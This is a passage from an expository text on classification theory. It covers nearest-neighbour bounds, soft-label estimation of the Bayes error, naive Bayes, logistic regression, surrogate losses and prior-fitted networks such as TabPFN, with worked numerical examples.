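Cover and Hart also showed how L_NN confines the Bayes error. Write r for the smaller of η and 1 − η, so that L* = E[r] and L_NN = E[2r(1 − r)]. Since r is at most 1/2, the factor 2(1 − r) is at least 1, and L_NN cannot be below L*. For the other side, L_NN = 2E[r] − 2E[r²]. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so L_NN is at most 2L* − 2(L*)². Together,

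L* ≤ L_NN ≤ 2L*(1 − L*).

With unlimited data, a rule that consults a single past case therefore errs less than twice as often as the best possible classifier, unless L* is zero, in which case both are perfect. Solving the right-hand inequality for L* gives

(1 − √(1 − 2L_NN)) / 2 ≤ L* ≤ L_NN.

If the limiting error rate is 0.18, the square root is 0.8 and the Bayes error L* lies between 0.10 and 0.18. L* is 0.10 if the less probable class has probability 0.10 at every input, and 0.18 if the two classes are equally likely in 36% of cases and the class is certain in the rest.

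Using more neighbours narrows the range. If the three nearest cases vote, the limiting error rate in the e-mail example falls from 25.6% to 22.2%, against a Bayes error of 18.5%. For any distribution, the limit never rises as the number of neighbours goes from three to five and so on, and it approaches L*.

These inequalities hold in the limit as n grows without bound, but an analyst measures the error rate at some finite n. In the fixed-class population, a nearest-neighbour rule with far fewer cases than there are inputs errs about half the time. Putting 0.5 into the formula gives a lower bound of 0.5, although the Bayes error is 0. The measured error rate is still a valid upper limit, but the lower bound can be trusted only if the sample is large enough for the limit to apply.

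### Estimates from soft labels

Repeated labels make it possible to estimate L_NN without close neighbours. If two people independently label the same item, and each label is a random draw from P(y|x), they disagree with probability 2η(1 − η). The rate of disagreement over many items estimates L_NN directly, at any sample size, so the inequalities of Cover and Hart apply to it. If two labellers disagree on 18% of items, the estimated Bayes error is between 10% and 18%.

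With more labels per item, one can estimate L* itself. A soft label is a probability attached to a case in place of a single class. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed simply averaging the uncertainty in the soft labels. If η₁, …, ηₙ are the true probabilities of class 1 for n randomly chosen items, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ_i min(η_i, 1 − η_i).

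The estimate's average over samples is exactly L*. With 10,000 items, the estimate has at least a 95% probability of being within 0.7 percentage points of L*. The method needs neither the inputs nor a trained model, so the number of features doesn't matter, and a hospital could use it without releasing patient records. Ishida and colleagues suggested from their experiments that the Vision Transformer, a neural network for images, had reached or was about to reach the Bayes error on benchmark datasets.

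The true η_i is unknown for real items, so people usually substitute the share of m annotators who chose class 1, which makes the estimate too low on average. For example, a message from group B has η = 0.6 and should contribute 0.4 to the average. Three annotators agree unanimously 28% of the time, and the message then contributes 0. Otherwise the minority share is 1/3, so the average contribution is 0.72 × 1/3 = 0.24. For the whole e-mail example, the estimate averages 12.8% instead of 18.5% with two or three annotators per message, and it is always zero with one.

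How large can this bias be? Ishida and colleagues proved that it vanishes as m grows, but their bound is loose. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved a much tighter one. The bias is never upward, and the average shortfall at an input is at most the smaller of

η(1 − η) / (m |2η − 1|) and about 1.25/√m.

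Far from the decision boundary the first expression applies, and doubling the number of annotators halves it. Near η = 1/2 the first expression becomes very large, so the second applies instead, and it shrinks more slowly as annotators are added. In the e-mail example, with 50 annotators per message, the average estimate is at most 0.9 points too low.

The bound depends on η, which is unknown, so Ushio and colleagues derived a version that needs only an upper limit on L*, such as the error rate of a good classifier. They applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after merging its six animal classes into one and its four vehicle classes into another. The soft labels are the CIFAR-10H vote shares, with about 50 votes per test image. A Vision Transformer misclassifies 0.05% of these images. If L* is at most 0.0005, then at most 0.8% of images can have a minority probability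 of 0.064 or more, because a larger share would raise the average minority probability above 0.0005. The shortfall is at most 0.177 on each of these images, which adds less than 0.0014 to the total. All other images add about 0.0014, so the bias is at most 0.00276.

The earlier bound gives 0.557 for the same data, which is useless because L* cannot exceed 0.5. The new bound is 200 times smaller but still more than five times the Vision Transformer's error rate of 0.0005, so it alone is not enough to determine whether the network has reached the Bayes error.

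### When the votes are not the class probabilities

CIFAR-10H has a more serious problem. When Ushio and colleagues put its soft labels into the averaging formula, the estimated Bayes error was higher than the Vision Transformer's error rate. A classifier's measured error rate can fall below the true Bayes error only by chance in a small test set.

They attribute the discrepancy to what the labellers saw. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs found by searching the web for each class name and then shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, so the recorded class describes the original picture. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken one and were often unsure. But the Vision Transformer works from the same small images, so the loss of detail cannot be the whole explanation. The votes record what people guess from a blurred picture, and a network may extract more from it than people do. In that case, a 70%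 vote share for "animal" doesn't mean that 70% of such images show animals.

Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating the soft labels does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the Bayes error. Soft labels are calibrated if, among items with soft label p, a fraction p belong to class 1. Suppose two equally common classes never share an input, so that L* = 0, and every item gets the soft label 0.5. Half of the items belong to class 1, so the labels are perfectly calibrated, but the averaging formula returns 0.5.

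The formula is wrong here because inputs with very different class probabilities may share the same calibrated label. It gives the Bayes error of an observer who sees only the soft label. That observer has less information than one who sees the input, so with perfectly calibrated labels the estimate can be too high but never too low.

What the estimate needs in addition is the right order. Ushio and colleagues assume that the distorted soft label is an unknown increasing function of the true η, so that an item with a higher η always has a higher soft label. They also use one ordinary label per item, drawn from the true distribution. For CIFAR-10 this is the recorded class. Their procedure, isotonic calibration, has three steps:

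1. Sort the items by soft label.
2. Find the sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that never decreases along this order and fits the recorded classes best, by the sum of squared differences.
3. Put these numbers into the averaging formula.

Suppose five sorted items have the classes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The sequence falls from 1 to 0 between the second and third items, so the best non-decreasing fit replaces both values with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The estimated Bayes error is (0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.2.

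If the order is right, the error of the estimate is, with high probability, at most a constant times n^(−1/3), plus a smaller term that shrinks like n^(−1/2). Halving the n^(−1/3) term takes eight times as many items. At n = 10,000, n^(−1/3) is about 0.046, but the theorem does not specify the constant. When the soft labels also contain random noise, as they do with a limited number of annotators, and the distorting function is nowhere too flat, the bound grows by a term proportional to the standard deviation of the noise.

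In practice the method did better than this guarantee. On simulated data with a known Bayes error, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the raw soft labels led to severe overestimates, while isotonic calibration gave plausible values. Another calibration method, which sorts the items into 25 bins, gave an implausible Bayes error for Fashion-MNIST, well above the error rate of an ordinary network.

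Since the true L* of a real dataset is unknown, Ushio and colleagues compared the methods with a test called FeeBee, which Cedric Renggli and others published in 2021. The test replaces each label, with probability ρ, by the result of a coin toss. This changes the Bayes error in a known way, to

ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)L*.

If a classifier with error rate u exists, L* lies between 0 and u, so the new Bayes error must lie between ρ/2 and ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)u. The score is how far the estimates fall outside this range, averaged over values of ρ. On CIFAR-10, isotonic calibration scored 0.0031 and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, scored 0.0028. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve with three parameters, scored 0.0240, about eight times worse. Platt scaling ranked among the best three on all six datasets, although no theorem guarantees that its estimates are correct.

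One of the six consists of 32,829 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The soft label is the average reviewer score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the ordinary label is the decision to accept or reject. The resulting estimate describes how well anyone could predict the committee's decisions, because the recorded class is the decision and not the quality of the paper. Ushio and colleagues are therefore too generous in interpreting it as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one.

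### The best possible value of other scores

The error rate is not the only score with a limit. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, a paper from September 2026, extended the soft-label method to two others. The balanced error rate is 1 minus the balanced accuracy, and its lowest possible value is

½ E[min(η(X)/π, (1 − η(X))/(1 − π))].

In the e-mail example this is 19.9%, which matches the best balanced accuracy of 80.1%.

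The other score, the AUC, applies to classifiers that give each case a number instead of a class. It is the probability that a random case from class 1 gets a higher number than a random case from class 0, with ties counting one half. Ranking the cases by η achieves the highest possible AUC, which is

1 − E[min(η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η))] / (2π(1 − π)),

where η and η′ belong to two independently drawn cases. For the three e-mail groups it is about 0.857. Both formulas divide by the class prior, so the error bounds worsen as one class becomes rarer. With distorted soft labels, isotonic calibration again gives a rate of n^(−1/3). The method does not cover distortions that differ arbitrarily from one item to the next, and the F1 score remains open.

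In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (November 2026), Sharma, Koç and colleagues estimate the lowest error rate possible when a classifier must treat two groups of people similarly. This can mean that the groups receive the answer 1 about equally often, or that the classifier correctly identifies about the same proportion of class 1 members in each. The best rule under such a constraint still compares η with a threshold, but each group has its own. Because these thresholds depend on the population, Sharma and colleagues estimate them from one part of the soft labels, then use the other part to estimate the error rate and the remaining difference between the groups. Repeating this with stricter and looser constraints traces a curve of the lowest error rate for each permitted difference.

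Their curve generally lay below the results of existing fair classifiers, as a lower limit should. This held even on census data where the soft labels came from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. However, a curve that is far too low would also lie below those results.

### Reading a benchmark score against the estimate

A long period without progress is weak evidence that scores on a benchmark have reached their limit. In word sense disambiguation, a program chooses which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, for example whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. For years, the best published systems scored between about 79% and 83%. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers review the test answers that a panel of models had flagged as suspicious. They changed 211 answers and removed 56 questions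 that had no answer. On the corrected test, the leading language models score close to 95%, and the best reaches 95.6%.

The two sets of scores were computed with different answer keys, so better models account for only part of the gap. But Philippov and colleagues also retrained three of the older systems on a corrected training corpus, without changing their design. The systems gained several points on test sets that the correction did not change, so the old plateau was not the Bayes error.

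It is harder to tell whether the remaining 5% is irreducible. On the difficult questions, the three lexicographers reached a Fleiss κ of 0.537, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is only moderate, but the questions were deliberately chosen to be hard, so it can't be converted into a Bayes error for the whole test. Merging closely related senses raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy, so the Bayes error depends on how finely the dictionary divides the classes.

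An estimated Bayes error is most useful when the gap between it and the best classifier's error rate is large compared with the uncertainty in both. If a classifier errs on 20% of cases and the estimate is 5 ± 1%, there is much room for improvement. If the classifier errs on 5.5%, more training or a larger model is unlikely to help much, and the remaining options are new features or better-defined classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images on which a network errs on 5 in 10,000, no current estimate is precise enough to show whether there is room for improvement.

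A classifier can score better than the estimated Bayes error by chance. On a test of 400 cases with a Bayes error of 5%, the Bayes classifier makes 20 mistakes on average with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so 14 mistakes would not be unusual. If chance does not explain the score, the estimate may be wrong, as with the raw CIFAR-10H labels, or the classifier may have had access to the test answers. A program that has memorised the answers can score 100% on any test, however uncertain the classes are. Ishida and colleagues proposed using the Bayes error to check for this kind of overfitting, but the comparison alone cannot distinguish a memorised test from a faulty estimate.

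## Ways to estimate the class probabilities from a sample

In practice, the designer of the e-mail filter has a sample of labelled messages but does not know the class probabilities. The plug-in rule is to estimate P(y|x) from the sample and choose the class with the highest estimate. Estimation methods differ mainly in what they assume about inputs that are not in the sample.

### Counting labels at one input

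The simplest case is an input that occurs many times. Suppose that m messages from group B have labels, each an independent draw from P(y|x). The proportion labelled "spam" estimates η = 0.6, and the plug-in rule gives the majority's answer. For odd m, the majority is wrong when fewer than half of the labels say "spam", which has probability

Σ_{j < m/2} C(m, j) 0.6^j 0.4^(m − j),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j labels out of m. This comes to about 32% with 5 labels, 15% with 25 and 2% with 101.

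As with a measured error rate, the chance fluctuation in the proportion of "spam" labels shrinks as 1/√m. The majority label is reliable only when this fluctuation is small compared with the distance from η to 1/2, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/(η − 1/2)². A group with η = 0.51 is ten times closer to 1/2 than group B, where η = 0.6, so it needs about 10,500 labels for its majority to be as reliable as group B's is with 101.

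With more than two classes, the most frequent label need not have a majority. Write γ for the difference between the two highest class probabilities. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the most frequent of m independent draws differs from the most probable one with probability at most

(K − 1) e^(−mγ²/2).

The paper is about answers sampled from AI systems, but the proof needs only independent draws, so it covers labels too.

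People use the same estimator when they ask a language model a question many times and take the most frequent answer. The vote converges to the model's most probable answer, which may not be the one most likely to be correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most frequent answer was correct for only 45%, and this figure barely changed after 64 samples. The gap was smaller for the three stronger models that Ma and Zhang (2026) tested on 150 competition questions in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*. Among 16 answers, at least one was correct in 87.7% of cases, and the most frequent one was correct in 78.4%.

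Thirty yes/no features allow more than a billion different inputs, so a new input will usually not match any in the sample exactly. Estimating its class probabilities therefore means using the labels of other inputs, and that requires an assumption about how the class probabilities at different inputs are related.

### Cells and neighbours

Some methods assume that similar inputs have similar class probabilities. A histogram classifier, for example, divides the range of the features into M cells of equal size. For every input in a cell, it estimates η as the proportion of training cases in that cell that belong to class 1.

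In the earlier example of students whose study hours are spread evenly from 0 to 4c, the error rate depends on the number of cells, even with unlimited data. The Bayes classifier predicts a pass above c hours and misclassifies 30.6% of students, which is the Bayes error. With a single cell, the estimated probability of passing is 0.598 for every student, so the rule always predicts a pass and misclassifies 40.2%. With two cells, the estimate is 0.45 below 2c hours and 0.74 above, and the error rate is 35.3%. With four cells, one edge lies at c, and the error rate equals the Bayes error.

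More cells also mean fewer cases in each. With 20 students, the four cells contain about five each. Students between c and 2c hours pass with an average probability of 0.59, and a majority vote among five of them gives the wrong answer for this cell about a third of the time. *Plug-in Rules and the Histogram Classifier* (Nowak, 2009) shows that when a cell's average probability is estimated from k cases, the expected error is at most 1/(2√k), which is 0.1 for 25 cases and 0.05 for 100. Smaller cells therefore follow η more closely but give noisier estimates, so the designer can use more cells as the sample grows.

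The method of k nearest neighbours lets the data determine the size of the cell. It finds the k training inputs closest to x and uses the proportion of class 1 among them:

η̂(x) = (1/k) Σ y_i, summed over the k nearest cases.

The neighbourhood is small where training cases are dense and large where they are sparse. With k = 1, the method is the nearest-neighbour rule and every estimate is 0 or 1. With k = n, the estimate for every input is the proportion of class 1 in the whole sample.

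The designer also has to choose a distance. If a bank describes its customers by age in years and income in dollars, a difference of $100 in income counts as much as a difference of 100 years in age, so the nearest neighbours are people with nearly the same income and almost any age. Rescaling the features changes the neighbours, and the right scale depends on how strongly each feature affects the class, which the designer may not know.

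### Class densities and naive Bayes

Generative methods estimate the class prior P(y) and the class-conditional distribution p(x|y) of the inputs, then compute P(y|x) using Bayes' theorem. Chow's cheque reader worked this way, with a density of voltages for each printed character.

One method is to assume a shape for the distribution of the features in each class. For example, if a feature follows a normal distribution in each of two equally common classes, with the same spread in both, the decision boundary is halfway between the two class averages. We then need to estimate only those two averages from the sample, so a few dozen cases may be enough. If the true distributions have a different shape, the boundary may be in the wrong place no matter how large the sample is.

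With many features, even p(x|y) is hard to estimate. For 30 yes/no features, a complete table of p(x|y) has about a billion entries per class. Naive Bayes avoids the table, because its independence assumption means that

p(x | y) = p(x₁ | y) × p(x₂ | y) × … × p(x_d | y).

It then needs only 30 numbers per class, and each is a simple proportion.

Mitchell, in *Bayesian Learning*, a textbook chapter, applies the method to records of 14 days, on 9 of which someone played tennis. The features are outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, which allow 36 kinds of day, so most kinds never occurred. One of the missing kinds is a sunny, cool, humid day with strong wind. Its two products, each starting with the class prior, are

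play: 9/14 × 2/9 × 3/9 × 3/9 × 3/9 ≈ 0.0053,

no play: 5/14 × 3/5 × 1/5 × 4/5 × 3/5 ≈ 0.0206.

Dividing the second number by the sum of the two gives an estimated probability of 0.795 that nobody plays. Direct counting would have given no estimate for such a day.

Small counts can ruin the product. Mitchell supposes that the true probability of strong wind on a day without tennis is 0.08. Five such days will most likely include no windy one, so the estimated proportion is 0, and a single factor of 0 makes the whole product 0 whatever the other features indicate. The usual remedy is to add s imaginary cases, a fraction p of which have the feature:

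(observed count + s p) / (number of cases + s).

With p = 1/2 and s = 2, a count of 0 out of 5 gives 1/7.

Dependent features cause a different kind of error, because naive Bayes counts the same evidence more than once. In the exercise from Lee's notes, the word "viagra" multiplies the odds of spam by 20. Suppose a second word appears in exactly the same messages. The second word adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 20 again. With a prior of 40% spam, the estimated probability of spam rises from 0.93 to 0.996, and the answer remains "spam". With a prior of 4%, it rises from 0.45 to 0.94, and the answer changes from "not spam" to "spam".

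Despite such errors, the method often classifies well, because a badly wrong probability, like the spam estimate of 0.996, can still be on the same side of 1/2 as the true one. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) discusses the method's surprisingly good results in many domains where the features clearly depend on one another.

### Fitting the probabilities directly

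Direct methods, also called discriminative, model P(y|x) without describing how the inputs are distributed. For two classes, a function f gives each input a score, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability:

η̂(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))).

In logistic regression, the score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, while in a neural network it is a much more flexible function with up to billions of adjustable weights. Either way, the score is the estimated log-odds, ln(η̂/(1 − η̂)), so a positive score means that class 1 is estimated to be more probable.

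Practitioners usually fit the weights by minimising the cross-entropy, which assigns a loss of −ln q to a case whose true class received probability q. This loss is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and 2.30 when q is 0.1.

Does minimising this penalty lead to the true probabilities? Fix an input x and write p_k for P(k|x). If the model gives class k the probability q_k, the expected penalty at x is −Σ_k p_k ln q_k. The expected penalty for giving the true probabilities is −Σ_k p_k ln p_k. The difference between the two is

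Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k) = −Σ_k p_k ln(q_k / p_k).

For every positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q_k/p_k shows that the difference is at least

−Σ_k p_k (q_k / p_k − 1) = Σ_k p_k − Σ_k q_k ≥ 0,

where the sums cover the classes with p_k > 0. The p_k add up to 1 and the q_k to at most 1. The difference is zero only if every q_k equals p_k, so the minimiser of the expected cross-entropy is P(y|x) itself.

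This difference is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2024), in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, point out that a model's excess cross-entropy is the average of this divergence over the inputs. They also note that a classifier doesn't need the probabilities themselves, since the sign of 2η(x) − 1 is enough to choose the class. Fitting the probabilities makes a network's error harder to bound in theory, because the best score, ln(η/(1 − η)), is infinite where the class is certain.

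For a message in group B, estimates of 0.6 and 0.9 both lead to the answer "spam" and an error rate of 40%. The expected cross-entropy is 0.673 for 0.6 and 0.984 for 0.9, so training to minimise it favours the correct probability, 0.6, even though the answer is the same. This helps if someone later applies a different threshold, for example because one kind of error is worse than the other.

The proof applies to the whole population and a model that can give any probability at any input. In a sample where no input repeats, such a model minimises cross-entropy by giving probability 1 to each recorded label, so designers have to limit the family of models or the amount of fitting.

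### Class densities or direct fitting

Naive Bayes with yes/no features and logistic regression both express the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and differ only in how they choose the weights. Naive Bayes sets each weight from the counts of one feature alone, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to fit the class labels.

In the example of the two words that always appear together, naive Bayes gives each word the weight ln 20, so together they multiply the odds by 400. Logistic regression can give them any weights that add up to ln 20, which multiplies the odds by 20, the correct factor. With unlimited data, logistic regression never has a higher cross-entropy than naive Bayes, because it finds the best weights in the family they share and naive Bayes may not.

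Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan compared naive Bayes and logistic regression on small samples in 2001. Under their assumptions, the sample size naive Bayes needs to get close to its own limiting error rate grows as the logarithm of the number of features, while the size logistic regression needs may grow in proportion to that number. Naive Bayes can therefore be better at first, but logistic regression overtakes it as data accumulate. Naive Bayes has this early advantage because it estimates each proportion separately, so a chance error in one weight does not affect the others.

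The size of this advantage depends on how wrong the independence assumption is. If the features are independent within each class, naive Bayes approaches the right limit, and does so faster than logistic regression. If they are strongly dependent, as words in e-mails are, its limit may be so poor that logistic regression is better even with a modest sample.

### Minimising training errors and its substitutes

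Since the goal is a low error rate, a designer could skip the probabilities and choose the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample. For many families of classifiers, finding that classifier takes too much computation. A straight line can divide 100 points in a plane into two labelled groups in at most 9,902 ways, and a computer can easily try them all. With 20 features instead of two, a hyperplane replaces the line and the maximum is about 10²¹ ways, which is too many to try.

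Searching step by step does not help much either. A small change in the weights usually leaves every answer as it was, so the number of mistakes stays the same and can't be used to choose the next step. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved it efficiently for every sample could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm.

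Practitioners therefore replace the 0/1 loss with a smoother penalty, called a surrogate loss, and minimise that instead. With classes y = +1 and y = −1, the classifier predicts the sign of its score f(x), so the product α = y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A surrogate φ(α) is high for negative α and falls as α rises. If φ is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards, and the score is a weighted sum of features, every local minimum of the average loss is also a global minimum, so a search cannot get stuck at a worse one.

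*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows when this substitution is safe. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if, at every input with η ≠ 1/2, a score with the wrong sign always has a higher expected loss than the best score. (Calibration of probabilities is a different property.) The paper proves that a convex φ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at α = 0 with a negative slope.

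When the surrogate is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − α), a classifier's excess error can never exceed its excess hinge loss. At an input with η = 0.6, for example, the best score is +1, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The best score that isn't positive is 0, with an expected loss of 1. A wrong answer therefore adds at least 0.2 to the expected hinge loss and exactly 0.2 to the probability of error, which rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The excess error is likewise no larger than the excess hinge loss at every other input.

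With other surrogates, the penalty for a wrong answer near the decision boundary is smaller. The truncated quadratic loss, max(0, 1 − α)², has a lowest expected value of 0.96 at η = 0.6, compared with 1 for a score of 0. The wrong answer adds only 0.04, the square of 0.2. Bartlett and colleagues derived the best possible guarantee of this kind for any surrogate:

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

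where the function ψ depends on the surrogate. It is θ for the hinge loss, θ² for the truncated quadratic and 1 − √(1 − θ²) for the exponential loss. The table shows what follows when a classifier's surrogate loss is 0.01 above the minimum.

| Surrogate | φ(α) | Best score at an input | Largest possible excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | +1 or −1 | 1 point |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − α)² | 2η − 1 | 10 points |
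| Exponential | e^(−α) | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 14 points |
| Logistic (cross-entropy) | ln(1 + e^(−α)) | ln(η/(1 − η)) | 14 points |

The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has the tightest guarantee, but the score that minimises it shows only which class is more probable. That score does not give the probability needed to decline doubtful cases or apply a threshold of 0.9. The scores that minimise the other three losses can be converted into η.

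A convex surrogate loss that always decreases can still fail to identify the more probable class. Bartlett and colleagues give the example φ(α) = e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0, which has a kink at 0. For any η between 1/3 and 2/3, the score with the lowest expected loss is exactly 0, so minimising this loss does not pick a class for group B.

### A family that leaves out the truth

The guarantee compares a classifier with the best of all possible functions. Practical methods search only a limited family of functions, and if that family leaves out the true probabilities, minimising the surrogate may select a poor member of the family even with unlimited data.

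Suppose that 90% of cases have x = 1 and belong to class +1, and the other 10% have x = 20 and belong to class −1. The model's score is f(x) = wx, with a single weight w. With a positive w, the classifier answers +1 for everything and errs on 10% of cases. With a negative w, it answers −1 for everything and errs on 90%. The average surrogate loss is

0.9 φ(w) + 0.1 φ(−20w),

and its slope at w = 0 is (0.9 − 2) φ′(0) = −1.1 φ′(0). Because φ′(0) is negative, this slope is positive, so the loss falls as w moves below zero. Every convex, classification-calibrated surrogate therefore selects a negative w and an error rate of 90%, although the same family contains a classifier that errs on 10%. The rare cases at x = 20 have scores 20 times as large, so they dominate the loss. Counting training errors directly would have selected the better classifier.

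According to *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), guarantees that compare a classifier with all possible functions give no information about a smaller family of functions. An H-consistency bound instead applies to a particular family H. It relates how far a classifier's 0/1 loss is above the best in H to how far its surrogate loss is above the best in H. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) notes that the hinge, logistic and exponential losses have such bounds for any family that can predict either class at each input, which includes linear models and neural networks.

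Such a bound also contains a term called the minimizability gap. This is the lowest average loss of any single member of the family, minus the average loss if each input could have its own best member. In the example, some w makes the logistic loss as close to zero as desired at x = 1, and another does so at x = 20, but no single w gets the average below about 0.68. With a gap this large, the bound allows almost any error rate, so it does not contradict the bad result. The gap is zero if the family contains every function, or if one of its members fits perfectly. Large neural networks come closer to containing every function than linear models do, but they also fit chance patterns in a small sample more easily.

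### Averaging over models

The methods so far each produce a single fitted model. But several models may be compatible with the same data, and the best answer takes all of them into account, as in the earlier example of three models with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Mitchell gives an example with the same probabilities in which each hypothesis determines the class with certainty. The first hypothesis implies "+" and the other two imply "−", so "−" has probability 0.6.

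The weights come from Bayes' theorem, applied to models instead of classes. Let D be the training sample and P(h) the prior probability of model h, which expresses how plausible h was before the data. Then

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) P(h),

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The posterior predictive probability of a class is its probability averaged over the models with these weights:

P(y | x, D) = Σ_h P(y | x, h) P(h | D).

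For a continuous family of models, an integral replaces the sum.

The argument for the Bayes classifier also applies once we condition on D, so the best choice is the class with the highest posterior predictive probability. If the prior is correct, meaning that the true model behaves like a random draw from it, no other use of the same data has a lower expected error. This expected error is an average over possible true models, so another method may do better for a particular one.

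Averaging can also give a classifier that differs from every model being averaged. Suppose there are three inputs, and each of Mitchell's hypotheses answers "+" at a different one and "−" at the other two. At every input, "−" has a probability of at least 0.6, so the best rule answers "−" everywhere, which none of the hypotheses does.

Because averaging over many models takes a lot of computation, Mitchell also describes the Gibbs algorithm, which draws one model at random according to the weights P(h|D) and uses its answer. Under suitable conditions, again including a correct prior, its expected error is at most twice that of the full average. In the example with the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the Gibbs algorithm errs with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, compared with 0.40 for the average. The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the nearest-neighbour bound: the predicted class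 and the true class are treated as independent draws from the same distribution.

The prior can outweigh a small sample. Suppose that a filter encounters a new kind of message, and that before any labels arrive every value of η between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After m labels, s of them "spam", the posterior predictive probability of spam is

(s + 1) / (m + 2).

Suppose all three sampled messages of one kind are labelled "spam". Simple counting estimates the probability of spam as 1. A uniform prior is equivalent to adding two imaginary messages, one of them spam, and gives (1 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 4/5. Naive Bayes classifiers use the same correction for small counts. If experience with other kinds of mail instead suggests a prior worth ten imaginary messages, one of them spam, the estimate is (1 + 3)/(10 + 3) ≈ 0.31, and the most probable class is "not spam" even though all three labels are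 "spam". Which classification is better depends on which prior is right, and three labels are too few to determine that.

### Networks trained to output the average

For realistic families of models, nobody can calculate the average exactly. The usual approach is to approximate it separately for each dataset, which can take a long time. A prior-fitted network does most of the work in advance, and TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables, is the best-known example. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes the training, which uses millions of artificial tables:

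1. Draw a random process that generates data from a prior that the designers have written as a computer program.
2. Use the process to generate a table, and hide the classes of some of its rows.
3. Give the network the labelled rows and the features of the hidden ones, and adjust its weights to lower the cross-entropy of its predictions for the hidden classes.

This works because, as proved earlier, the true probability of the class given everything the network receives minimises the expected cross-entropy. Here the network receives both x and the labelled sample D, so the minimiser is P(y|x, D) under the designers' prior. A user can then give the trained network a real table with labelled rows, and it outputs class probabilities for new rows without further training.

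The network only approximates this minimiser. TabPFN-3.5, for example, averages eight predictions made from differently ordered copies of the same table. If the prior favours no particular order, the exact probability is the same for all eight copies, so any differences between the predictions come from the network's error, which averaging reduces.

The first version of TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 features. The second, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, raised the limits to 10,000 rows and 500 features. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) describes a version for up to a million rows and 6,000 features.

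A TabPFN-3.5 model ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a public benchmark for such predictions. The most accurate variant beat the best method that isn't a pretrained network of this kind on 96% of the data splits, and the best rival network on 57%. The standard version takes a fifth as long as AutoGluon 1.6, which tunes and combines many conventional models, and leads it by 130 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, that means doing better about two times out of three.

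TabPFN-3.5 does less well on data that are large or break the i.i.d. assumption. The BeyondArena benchmark includes temporal tables, where the test cases come from a later period, and grouped tables, where they come from a hospital or country absent from the training rows. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on this benchmark, but tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks do better on the grouped, temporal and large tables. When Prior Labs leave out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best methods on grouped and temporal data, so part of its weakness on these data is due to size. Computing time also limits its use on large tables, because above about 128,000 rows it grows with the square of the number of rows.

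All such networks depend on the prior their designers chose. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which presents a rival set of networks, states that the method works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about the probabilities, since training rewards the network for reproducing the uncertainty of the artificial tables. For version 3.5, Prior Labs added artificial tables with many features and with test rows from unfamiliar groups, and results on real tables of these kinds improved. The company also doubled the width of the network and changed how it encodes numbers, so the new prior may explain only part of the gain.

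## How errors in estimated probabilities become wrong decisions

Counting, naive Bayes, logistic regression and prior-fitted networks all produce estimates that differ from the true class probabilities. The plug-in rule chooses the class with the highest estimated probability, and this choice can be right even when the estimates are far off. The rule loses accuracy only at inputs where it chooses a different class from the Bayes classifier.

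### The cost of a changed decision

Take two classes, and let h be the plug-in rule, which answers 1 when η̂(x) > 1/2. Where h gives the same answer as the Bayes classifier h*, it errs with the same probability, the smaller of η and 1 − η. Where it gives the other answer, it errs with the larger of the two. The difference between them is |2η − 1|, so averaging over the population gives

L(h) − L* = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{h(X) ≠ h*(X)} ].

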